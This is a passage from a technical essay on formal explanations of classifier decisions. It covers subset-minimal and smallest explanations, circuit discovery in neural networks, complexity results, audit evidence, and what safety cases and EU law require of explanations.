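These results don't carry over directly to abductive explanations. The rationales came with no guarantee that the decision would stay the same if the other words changed. The study also compared lengths that differed by up to a factor of five, whereas in most of the measurements above, a subset-minimal explanation was less than 1.5 times as large as a smallest one. To test whether this smaller difference matters, an experiment would have to show readers both kinds of explanation for the same decisions.

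The number of features may also be a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to read, especially for images. Bassan and Katz grouped neighbouring pixels into "bundles" and applied deletion to whole bundles, keeping or freeing all the pixels in each one together. Every run then finished within the hour. The explanations contained more pixels but fewer separate pieces, and Bassan and Katz found them easier to understand, based on their own impression of sample images.

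## Minimal circuits inside neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer how a network gets from its input features to its decision, which abductive explanations don't show. They often look for a circuit, a set of internal components that reproduces some behaviour without the rest of the network. Like sets of features, circuits can be subset-minimal or cardinality-minimal. But adding a component to a working circuit can break it, so deletion doesn't reliably find even a subset-minimal circuit, although it does find a subset-minimal set of features.

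### What counts as a circuit

A circuit's components may be neurons, filters in an image classifier, or attention heads, which pass information between words in a language model. Some researchers select connections between components instead. The size of a circuit depends on this choice, since one filter or head can do as much computation as many neurons.

To test a circuit, we run the network but replace the value of every component outside the circuit. This is called patching. The simplest replacement is zero; others are the component's average over a dataset and its value on a different input. The circuit is sufficient for an input if the patched network's output matches the full network's output, exactly or within a chosen tolerance.

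If the components outside a circuit are replaced with zeros, checking the circuit on one input takes a single run of the network, far less computation than checking whether a set of input features is sufficient. But this tests only one replacement, which may be unrealistic. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that critics consider zero arbitrary because a component may never have output it during training.

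### Adding a component can break a circuit

Hadad and colleagues give a small network in which upward closure fails. It has one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units. Units 1 and 2 both compute ReLU(x), unit 3 passes x on unchanged, and the output is

unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 = x.

The table shows the output of every possible circuit, first with the missing units set to zero and then with them set to their values on a second input z.

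| Units kept | Missing units set to 0 | Missing units copied from z | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | z | no |
| {1} | x | x | yes |
| {2} | −x | 2z − x | no |
| {3} | x | x | yes |
| {1,2} | 0 | z | no |
| {1,3} | 2x | 2x − z | no |
| {2,3} | 0 | z | no |
| {1,2,3} | x | x | yes |

Unit 3 is sufficient alone, but units 1 and 3 together are not, because nothing cancels unit 1. Realistic replacement values don't fix this, since the same circuits fail in both columns.

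Deletion starts with all three units and returns all three, because removing any one of them changes the output. One unit would have been enough. Hadad and colleagues extend the example to any number of cancelling pairs. With 100 pairs, deletion keeps 201 units, although one is still enough.

The proof for deletion relied on upward closure. Without it, a single pass may even return a circuit from which any one component could be removed without changing the output. Suppose three units add 1, −1 and 0.5 to a score, and the network outputs 1 if the total is positive. Testing units 3, 1 and 2 for deletion, in that order, goes as follows.

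| Unit tested | Score without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | keep |
| 1 | −0.5 | keep |
| 2 | 1.5 | remove |

The pass returns {1,3}, although either unit alone is sufficient. As with probabilistic explanations, repeating the pass until nothing changes gives a locally minimal circuit that may not be subset-minimal.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, propose a property that is weaker than subset-minimality and takes very little computation to achieve. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it is sufficient and we know at least one neuron in it, called a breaking point, whose removal makes it insufficient. In their terms, a "minimal" circuit is subset-minimal and a "minimum" circuit is a smallest one.

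An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how these properties differ. A network has two binary inputs, a and b, and six units. Unit 1 equals b, units 2 and 3 equal a, units 4 and 5 are 1 when a and b differ, and unit 6 is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1, so it always equals b.

| Circuit | Strongest property | Why nothing stronger holds |
|---|---|---|
| all six units | quasi-minimal | we can remove unit 6 |
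| {1,2,3} | locally minimal | we can remove 2 and 3 together |
| {2,4} | subset-minimal | {1} is smaller |
| {1} | smallest | |

The circuit {1,2,3,4,5} is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five units changes the output, although the paper gives it as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

To find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input, Adolfi and colleagues put the neurons in some order and use binary search to find a point where removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. Such a point must exist if the full network works and the empty one doesn't, even without upward closure. For 1,000 neurons, the search takes about ten runs.

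The circuit the search returns may be far from small. If only one of a network's 1,000 neurons produces the behavior and it comes first in the order, the search returns the whole network with that neuron as its breaking point. We learn that this neuron matters but nothing about the other 999. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, to get smaller circuits.

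### How hard the stronger kinds are

Adolfi and colleagues study networks of ordinary ReLU layers and set removed neurons to zero. They distinguish circuits that match the network on one given input from circuits that match it on every input.

| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | polynomial | open |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
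| Decide whether a circuit with at most k neurons exists | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Requiring the circuit in the last row to be subset-minimal would not change the answer, because every sufficient circuit contains a subset-minimal one.

Explaining one decision of a ReLU network by its input features is harder than explaining the whole model that way. With circuits, explaining one decision is easier, because the circuit has to match the network on one input rather than many.

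The NP-hardness proof for one input again uses the clique problem. For the party where A, B and C all know one another and D knows only C, the network has ten neurons: an input, an output, one for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. A pair's neuron is active only if the circuit contains both people's neurons, and the output is 1 only if at least three pairs are active. The smallest circuit has eight neurons: the input, the output, and those for A, B, C and their three pairs. If A and C were strangers, the three remaining pairs would involve all four people, so the smallest circuit would have nine neurons.

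No connection in this network has a negative weight, so adding a neuron never breaks a circuit. Deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal circuit, though it may not be the smallest. If deletion removes the neuron for the pair A–B first, the circuit has to keep the neurons for the other three pairs and all four people, and deletion stops at nine neurons instead of eight.

The same construction has four layers however many people are at the party, so keeping networks shallow does not make the problem easy. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and that for some ratio above 1, none can always find a circuit within that ratio of the smallest size.

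Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain the mixed record of practical methods. A well-known 2023 algorithm by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time when doing so barely changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this algorithm suits the search for quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many unnecessary components. They also expect circuits that match a model on test data to fail on other inputs, because matching it on all inputs is a harder problem.

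### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers to check circuits on whole regions of inputs instead of samples. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance. One version lets the input vary within a small region. Another keeps the input fixed and lets the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that some input in a region would produce.

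They tested deletion with the first version on four image networks, setting missing components to zero. Each circuit had to work on three images and on copies with small pixel changes. The table compares these circuits with ones that deletion found by checking only the three original images.

| Network | Components | Size, images only | Share that hold on the whole region | Size, verified | Time, verified |
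|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the verified circuits hold on the whole region, and on average they have at most about three more components. The verifier proves that they are sufficient, but not that they are minimal in any of the senses above.

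For minimality, Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which upward closure returns, so that one pass of deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit:

- The circuit must pass both versions of the check at once.
- The region that supplies replacement values must contain the region of inputs.
- The components' values must be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if some components can take certain values on one input and others can take certain values on another, a third input must produce both sets of values together.

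Under these conditions, a component that we add to a circuit can only take values that we already allowed as replacements when checking the smaller circuit, so checking the larger circuit involves no new cases. The three-unit network fails the last condition because its units always have equal values.

In a network with several layers of components, the last condition can hold only if the later layers are constant over the whole region. Suppose the first layer has values A on one input and A′ on another, and the second layer has values B and B′ on those inputs. The condition requires some input to produce A together with B′. But the first layer's values determine the second's, so A always comes with B, and B′ must equal B. All four test networks have at least two layers of components, so the theorem is not useful for understanding their circuits.

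The same gap affects the paper's search for smallest circuits. The search collects "blocking sets", sets of components whose removal breaks the full network, and computes their smallest hitting set. If upward closure holds, the size of this hitting set is a lower bound on circuit size, by the same reasoning as for contrastive explanations. On the three-unit network, however, removing any single unit breaks the output, so the computed bound is three, although one unit is sufficient.

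Hadad and colleagues ran this search for 50 MNIST images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, using thousands of verification queries per image. Deletion found no circuit smaller than the bound, and some of its circuits matched the bound. We would expect this if upward closure held for these networks. It doesn't prove that the matching circuits are the smallest, because deletion and the bound also agree in the three-unit network, where both are wrong.

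Circuits often change when researchers use different example data to find them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running an existing discovery algorithm on random subsamples of the data and certifying that the choice of components is stable. This doesn't guarantee minimality, because a stable circuit can still contain components that it doesn't need.

### The distance to language models

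Researchers usually judge language-model circuits by experiments, not proofs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs nearly as well as the full model, complete if it includes every component the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if all its components are necessary. To test minimality, researchers often remove random components from the circuit and measure how much the behaviour changes.

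This test is closest to local minimality, but weaker because it covers only the removals and inputs the researchers try. The three-unit network would pass if they removed one unit at a time, even though two of its units are unnecessary. So when researchers call a language-model circuit minimal, they have usually not ruled out a smaller one, even inside the circuit they report.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues write in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that earlier automated methods for finding these circuits relied on either inefficient search or inaccurate approximations. Their method instead treats choosing which connections to keep as an optimisation problem, which scales better but doesn't prove that the resulting circuit is minimal.

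The main obstacle to provable methods is the computation each check requires, because the verifier has to reason about the full model and the circuit together, and transformers remain very difficult to verify. The number of components matters less. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, only twice the 72 filters in the CIFAR-10 network. Hadad and colleagues expect their approach to work on larger models as verifiers improve. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term, though ARC supports research on compact proofs about small models as a starting point for alternatives.

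## What each kind of safety claim needs from an explanation

Exact proofs are feasible only for fairly small models, so a safety argument should include no more proof than its claims require. A developer might make the following six claims about one decision of a model, where p is a feature and k is a number.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| These features guarantee the decision | they form a sufficient set |
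| The decision depends on feature p | the other features together are not sufficient |
| Feature p plays no part | no subset-minimal explanation contains p |
| No k features alone can force the decision | every sufficient set has more than k features |
| A reviewer can read the reason | some sufficient set has at most k features |
| Changing k features cannot flip the decision | every contrastive explanation has more than k features |

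Of the six claims, only the claim that p plays no part refers to subset-minimal explanations, and it concerns all of them, not just the one that deletion returns. None of the six requires a smallest explanation, although knowing its size would be enough to determine whether k features can force the decision.

### Guaranteeing a decision

Suppose a lender tells a regulator that its model approves everyone with a high income and a clean repayment history. This claim is true exactly when those two feature values form a sufficient set, which takes one check to verify. If a high income alone is enough, the lender could have made a stronger claim, but the original claim is still true.

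If a sufficient set of features is still sufficient after one is dropped, the guarantee extends to more inputs. That is a reason to run deletion, but not to prefer the explanation with the fewest features, because one with more features can cover more inputs. For example, fixing one feature that has 100 equally common values covers 1% of applicants, while fixing three independent yes/no features, each split evenly, covers 12.5%.

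The values that the check allows the other features to take matter more. Some tools for image classifiers replace all the other pixels with a single masking value. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give an example in which a few pixels from a photo of a ladybug are enough for the class "ladybug" when everything else is masked. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photo changes the class to "eft", a young newt. The original pixels are therefore not sufficient in the sense used here, and they would not support a claim that they guarantee the decision.

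### Depending on one feature

We can find out whether a decision depends on p by checking whether all the other features together are sufficient for it. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that this one check determines whether p is necessary. This matches the earlier result that a feature is necessary if and only if changing it alone can flip the decision.

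For a yes/no feature this takes almost no computation, even for a neural network, because we only have to flip p and run the model again.

The result applies to one applicant. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a guarantor and a job, or who owns a home. For an applicant with a guarantor and a job but no home, the guarantor is necessary, but homeowners don't need one. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if two inputs get the same decision but differ in a feature that is necessary for the first, the two decisions share no explanation.

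A regulator may want the stronger assurance that the lender approves nobody without a guarantor. This is a claim about sufficiency, because it is true exactly when "no guarantor" alone guarantees a refusal. Bassan and colleagues study another strong version, in which feature p must be necessary for every decision the model makes. If p is a yes/no feature, flipping it would then have to reverse every approval and every refusal, which few sensible models would do.

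### Playing no part

Let p be a feature that the lender should not use, such as living in a favoured district. An applicant has p, a good income and a clean history. The table shows two possible rules for approval.

| Rule | Subset-minimal explanations | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| p OR (income AND history) | {p} and {income, history} | {p} |
| income OR (p AND history) | {income} and {p, history} | {income} |

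Under the first rule, deletion returns {income, history} if it tries to remove p first, so a reader would not learn that p alone is enough for approval. The smallest explanation, {p}, would show this. Under the second rule, the smallest explanation is {income}, and p appears only in the larger one. A single subset-minimal or cardinality-minimal explanation can therefore leave out a feature that the model uses.

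To show that p plays no part in a decision, we have to show that it is irrelevant, meaning that no subset-minimal explanation contains it. The definition requires minimality because the set of all features is always sufficient, so every feature would otherwise count as relevant. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sailor who finds that nobody has turned up for the usual Wednesday race. "Wednesday" together with either calm weather or a storm would explain this, so "Wednesday" is necessary, while "calm" and "storm" are relevant but not necessary. "Raining" could be added to either explanation without making it wrong, but it contributes nothing. The paper calls features that are relevant but not necessary "facets", and p is a facet in both loan examples.

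Showing that p does play a part is easier. Huang and colleagues prove that a single sufficient set is enough, if removing p makes it insufficient. The set need not be minimal, because every subset-minimal explanation inside it must contain p. Under the second rule, {p, history} is such a set.

A contrastive explanation C that contains p is also enough to show that p is relevant. The set made up of p and all the features outside C is sufficient, because the features still free are only part of C and cannot flip the decision. If we free p as well, all of C is free and the decision can flip. Conversely, every relevant feature appears in some contrastive explanation.

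### Weaker versions of "no part"

Some claims about protected features don't require showing that the features are irrelevant. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Suppose a loan is approved under the rule p OR (income AND history), where p is the protected feature. The approval of an applicant with all three features is unbiased, because {income, history} guarantees it. The classifier is still biased, because an applicant with a good income and a poor history gets the loan only with p.

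They also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when some decision has a subset-minimal explanation that contains a protected feature. So if the protected feature p is relevant to even one unbiased decision, changing p would change the outcome for some other applicant.

With several protected features, we have to free them all at once. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a university admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. He is still admitted if we change only his sex or only his town, but he is rejected if we change both. The decision is therefore biased, although neither protected feature is necessary on its own.

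Deletion can test a decision for bias if it tries to remove the protected features first, because it then removes all of them exactly when the other features are sufficient. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses deletion and states that subset-minimal explanations are enough for its purpose. They are enough for this test, but only if the protected features come first, because in any other order deletion might return an explanation with a protected feature even though another explanation has none.

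*Beyond Verification* (2025) applies a similar test to privacy. It calls a decision "fully open" if at least one explanation contains no private features, and treats such decisions as inherently safe. This makes sense if the observer knows all of an applicant's open features, because the approval then reveals nothing about p. But if the observer knows only the applicant's income, an approval under the first loan rule means that the applicant has p or a clean history, which makes p more likely.

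### How hard it is to decide relevance

For a decision tree, we can list all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time and check whether any of them contains p. For most other models, deciding whether p is relevant is hard. The table compares deciding whether p is relevant to one decision with deciding whether it affects any decision.

| Model | Is p relevant to this decision? | Does p ever matter? |
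|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| Free binary decision diagram | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Linear classifier | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

The entries for the last three models follow from results by Bassan and colleagues, who state them for the opposite question, whether p is redundant. They call the decision diagrams "decision trees", but relevance is easy to decide for ordinary trees, as Huang and colleagues note. Relevance is also NP-hard for monotone classifiers and Σ₂ᵖ-hard for rule sets.

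For linear classifiers, the difficulty of deciding relevance has little to do with finding explanations, since sorting finds a smallest explanation but deciding relevance involves the subset-sum problem. Suppose four features have weights 15, 10, 6 and 1, all have the value 1, and p is the one with weight 1. If the threshold is 17, the smallest explanations contain the feature with weight 15 and one of those with weights 10 and 6, so none contains p. But p is still relevant, because 10 + 6 + 1 is exactly 17 and those three features form a subset-minimal explanation. If the threshold is 18, p is irrelevant, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 17.

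Huang and colleagues prove that it is hard to decide whether a feature is relevant for a monotone classifier, meaning that it appears in some subset-minimal explanation. They turn a logical formula into a classifier that has two features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and an extra feature p. The classifier outputs 1 if both features of some variable are 1, or if p is 1 and the chosen truth values satisfy the formula. At the input where every feature is 1, a subset-minimal explanation that contains p cannot contain both features of any variable, because those two would be sufficient without p. It therefore contains at most one truth value per variable, and these values must satisfy the formula. So p is relevant exactly when the formula can be true.

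Their algorithm for monotone classifiers uses a SAT solver to generate candidate sets that contain p, and rules out other sets each time a candidate fails. For the rule income OR (p AND history), it might run as follows.

| Set proposed | Is it sufficient? | Still sufficient without p? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | no | | later sets must contain income or history |
| {p, income} | yes | yes | later sets must leave out income |
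| {p, history} | yes | no | p is relevant |

If the rule were income OR history, the last set would still be sufficient without p, and later sets would have to leave out history too. No set would then satisfy all the conditions, which would prove that p is irrelevant. Each round takes at most two sufficiency checks, but there may be exponentially many rounds.

Arenas and colleagues prove more generally that, for Boolean classifiers whose sufficiency check takes polynomial time, a fixed number of SAT calls is enough to decide whether a feature is relevant, however large the classifier is. Each call may still take exponential time, because the solver has to find a sufficient set and show that it is no longer sufficient without the feature.

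For a neural network, proving that p never matters is easier than proving that it plays no part in one decision. A verifier can check whether two copies of the network, given inputs that agree on everything except p, can reach different decisions. If they can't, p is irrelevant to every decision; otherwise, the verifier returns two applicants who differ only in p and get different results. A developer who has stopped p from affecting the model's decisions should therefore prove the claim for the whole model. Neither proof rules out proxies, since a model that ignores ethnicity can still use a postcode that largely reveals it.

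### Forcing a decision and reading the reason

An image classifier may rely on a shortcut, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, or contain a planted trigger, which is a small pattern that forces a chosen class. We can rule out that some k pixels in an image force its class only if we know that every sufficient set has more than k pixels.

To support the claim that no ten features force a decision, we need to prove that the smallest explanation has at least 11 features. We don't need to find that explanation or know its exact size. A long explanation found by deletion is no evidence for the claim, because a much shorter one may exist.

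The bound covers only the values in this image, so it cannot rule out a trigger that the image does not contain. Bassan and colleagues mention "absolute" sufficient reasons, the smallest sets of feature values that would force a class on any input. The bound also doesn't rule out triggers that work 99% of the time, because they are not sufficient sets. Ruling those out would require a lower bound on the size of δ-sufficient sets.

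The claim that a reviewer can read the reason for a decision requires the opposite. If a reviewer can take in k features, some sufficient set must have at most k. A model whose every decision has a three-feature explanation is easy to review, but three features are also enough to force each of its decisions. A developer who wants both readable reasons and no small triggers has to use a larger k for readability than for triggers.

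For readability, any sufficient set within a size limit will do. The limit is necessary because a sufficient set can be long. If the limit is seven features and deletion returns six, finding a set of five would not change the result. If deletion returns nine, we can try deleting features in other orders, and stop if a lower bound on the size reaches eight, because then no sufficient set meets the limit. Choosing the best limit requires reader studies, like the earlier one on text rationales.

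### Resisting small changes

The number of features we must change to flip a decision depends on its contrastive explanations. We can learn little about that number from the size of an abductive explanation.

| Classifier, with all n features at 1 | Smallest abductive explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 AND … AND xn | n features | 1 feature |
| x1 OR x2 OR … OR xn | 1 feature | n features |

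The first decision flips if any one feature changes, despite its long explanation, whereas the second has a one-feature explanation but flips only if every feature changes. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the smallest number of feature changes that flips a decision is a known measure of robustness, and that the changed features form a smallest contrastive explanation.

To prove that changing up to k features of an input x cannot change the decision, we can use a verifier to check whether any input that differs from x in at most k features gets a different decision. For neural networks, deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so this claim is easier to settle in general than the claim that no set of k features forces the decision.

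Abductive explanations that do not overlap can also give a lower bound on how many features must change to flip the decision, because any change that flips it must alter at least one feature in each explanation. In the running example, {1} and {2,3} share no features, so at least two features must change. The explanations do not have to be minimal for this argument, but smaller ones leave more features available for other explanations that do not overlap with them.

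This measure counts how many features change, not by how much, so a pixel that goes from black to white counts as one change. The small regions used by VeriX instead allow many pixels to change slightly. A proof of one kind of robustness therefore does not establish the other.

### What an auditor would check

An auditor who does not trust the developer's software needs evidence they can check independently. Some claims are easy to check this way. To show that a set of features is not sufficient, the developer can provide an input that matches the original on those features but gets a different prediction, and the auditor can confirm this by running the model on that input.

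Proving that no such input exists takes more work. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes certificates as trees that repeat the verifier's case splits. Each leaf has a list of numbers that shows why the linear constraints in that case contradict one another. The auditor checks every leaf with a small, separate program. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

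| Claim | Evidence | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The set is sufficient | a proof that no input breaks it | checks every leaf of the tree |
| No feature can be removed from it | one counterexample per feature | runs the model once per feature |
| No sufficient set has k or fewer features | inputs with a different decision | runs the model on each, then checks that no k features hit all the differences |

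Once an auditor has confirmed that a set is sufficient, confirming that it is subset-minimal takes little extra work. For an explanation with 200 pixels, the auditor runs the network 200 times, once on the developer's counterexample for each pixel. If the checks for some pixels timed out, as happened with the largest networks, the developer has no counterexamples for those pixels and cannot claim subset-minimality.

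A collection of contrastive examples can prove that nothing shorter exists, by the hitting set argument from earlier. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a good income, a clean history, savings or a guarantor, and a job or a home. An applicant has all six, and the lender explains the approval by income, history, savings and job. It gives the auditor four variants of the application that the model refuses:

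- one without the income
- one without the clean history
- one with neither savings nor guarantor
- one with neither job nor home

The auditor runs the model on all four. Every sufficient set must contain a feature from each of these four non-overlapping groups, so no explanation has fewer than four features. The lender's four-feature set has been proved sufficient, so it is a smallest explanation.

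Counting groups that don't overlap can understate how many features an explanation needs. Suppose a model approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions. An applicant who meets all three would lose the loan by failing any two, so the groups are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Every two groups overlap, so counting proves only that at least one feature is needed. But no single feature is in all three groups, so at least two are needed. For larger collections, the auditor would need a solver's proof, which doesn't involve the network, that no set of k features includes at least one from every group.

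Each item in a proof that no shorter explanation exists can be easier to check than a single proof of sufficiency. But the developer may need a huge number of items, as with the classifier that requires 50 of 100 features, even though a short argument about the weights would be enough there. A partial collection still gives a lower bound, which Bassan and Katz use to limit how much larger an explanation can be than the smallest one. The hitting set search described by Ignatiev and colleagues produces both kinds of evidence if it finishes.

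### Whether to insist on a smallest explanation

The main argument for using smallest explanations in an audit is that their size does not depend on the search. Two honest developers who delete features in different orders can report explanations of 12 and 30 features for the same decision, but all smallest explanations of that decision have the same size. An auditor can therefore use them to compare two models or to check whether an update changed the basis of a decision.

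A fixed rule for which explanation to report also makes it harder to choose a flattering one. A lender that decides by p OR (income AND history) and may report any subset-minimal explanation can truthfully cite income and history and leave out p. If it has to report the smallest explanation, it must disclose that it uses p.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how a provider can get round such a rule. In its example, the provider uses counterfactuals, which suggest changes that would alter a decision, and wants to avoid reporting one that changes gender. Ranking the counterfactuals by how few features they change leaves many ties, so the provider says it ranked them by distance instead. Distance is a common and reasonable criterion, but its scaling favours changes to continuous features over changes to categorical ones such as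 gender. The provider's preferred explanation now comes first, and the provider can claim it followed a neutral rule.

There can also be several smallest explanations to choose from. The six-feature lender has four, because each includes either savings or the guarantor, and either the job or the home. The developer also decides what counts as one feature. If the developer records p as three separate answers that must all be "yes", the first loan rule has a three-feature explanation based on p and a two-feature explanation based on income and history. The smallest explanation then leaves out p, although the lender's policy is the same.

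An auditor can limit the provider's choice by setting the deletion order, which takes much less computation than an exact search for a smallest explanation. If the verifier is deterministic, the result is then reproducible and the provider can't select it. Neither this explanation nor a smallest one proves that p is irrelevant, because each is only one explanation. I would therefore reserve exact search for claims about size.

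### Inputs that cannot occur

Each of the six claims concerns a single decision, so a lender with a million customers would have to establish it a million times. Sufficient sets help a little, because a guarantee for one applicant covers everyone with the same values on the features in the set. Claims about the whole model avoid the repetition but are often too strong to be true.

The other shared limit is that the definitions cover every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Whether this makes a claim safer or weaker depends on the claim. The table shows what happens to a claim we have proved for all inputs when we consider only the possible ones.

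| Claim | Does it still hold for possible inputs? |
|---|---|
| These features guarantee the decision | yes |
| The decision depends on p | not always, the input that flips it may be impossible |
| No subset-minimal explanation contains p | not always |
| No k features alone can force the decision | not always |
| Some sufficient set has at most k features | yes |
| Changing k features cannot flip the decision | yes |

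Triggers are the most worrying case. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have neither a job nor a bank account. Over all inputs, the explanation of a refusal needs both facts. But if everyone with a job has an account, "no account" is enough by itself. So a proof that no single feature can force a refusal, though correct over all inputs, would not hold for the applicants the lender actually sees.

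*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) examines explanations that only have to hold for inputs satisfying known constraints. Every ordinary explanation contains one of these, so constraints can make explanations shorter. But these explanations can also include features that the classifier never uses. Suppose a model approves exactly the applicants who have a job, and everyone with a mortgage has a job. For an applicant with both, {mortgage} is a subset-minimal explanation under the constraint, although the model ignores mortgages. So a feature's presence in an explanation under constraints does not show that the model uses it.

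{job} and {mortgage} each have one feature, so they can't be ranked by size. Cooper and Amgoud instead compare the sets of possible inputs that the explanations cover. Everyone with a mortgage also has a job, but some people with jobs have no mortgage, so {job} covers more people and their definition discards {mortgage}.

In another of their examples, counting features does help. A classifier uses only the last of n yes/no features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least n/2 (rounded down) of the others are 1. With 20 features, all at 1, the decision has 92,378 explanations with ten features each and one with a single feature. Deletion can return any of them, but the smallest explanation is the feature that the classifier uses. Their coverage rule selects it too.

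These explanations are much harder to find. Cooper and Amgoud suggest looking only at a sample of the possible inputs, which greatly reduces the complexity but can make the explanations of different decisions inconsistent with one another.

For images, nobody can write down the constraints that make an input realistic, so a second model has to judge which inputs are. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, prove that the difficulty of finding an explanation then depends mainly on this detector. A decision tree might be enough to tell images of 0 from images of 1, and finding a subset-minimal explanation for it would take polynomial time. But detecting whether an image shows either digit, rather than a cat, may take a neural network, and explaining the tree's decisions on realistic images is then NP-hard. The guarantee also doesn't cover real images that the detector wrongly rejects,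 so an explanation may fail on them.

### What safety cases and laws ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a pattern for arguing that a machine-learning model is interpretable, so explanations already have a place in such arguments. The kind of minimality a developer has to prove depends on the claim the explanation supports.

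European law is less specific about what an explanation must contain than any of the six claims. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not mention sufficient sets or minimality. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that an explanation under data protection law must be concise and intelligible, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. Of the explanations discussed here, a contrastive one is closest to what the court described.
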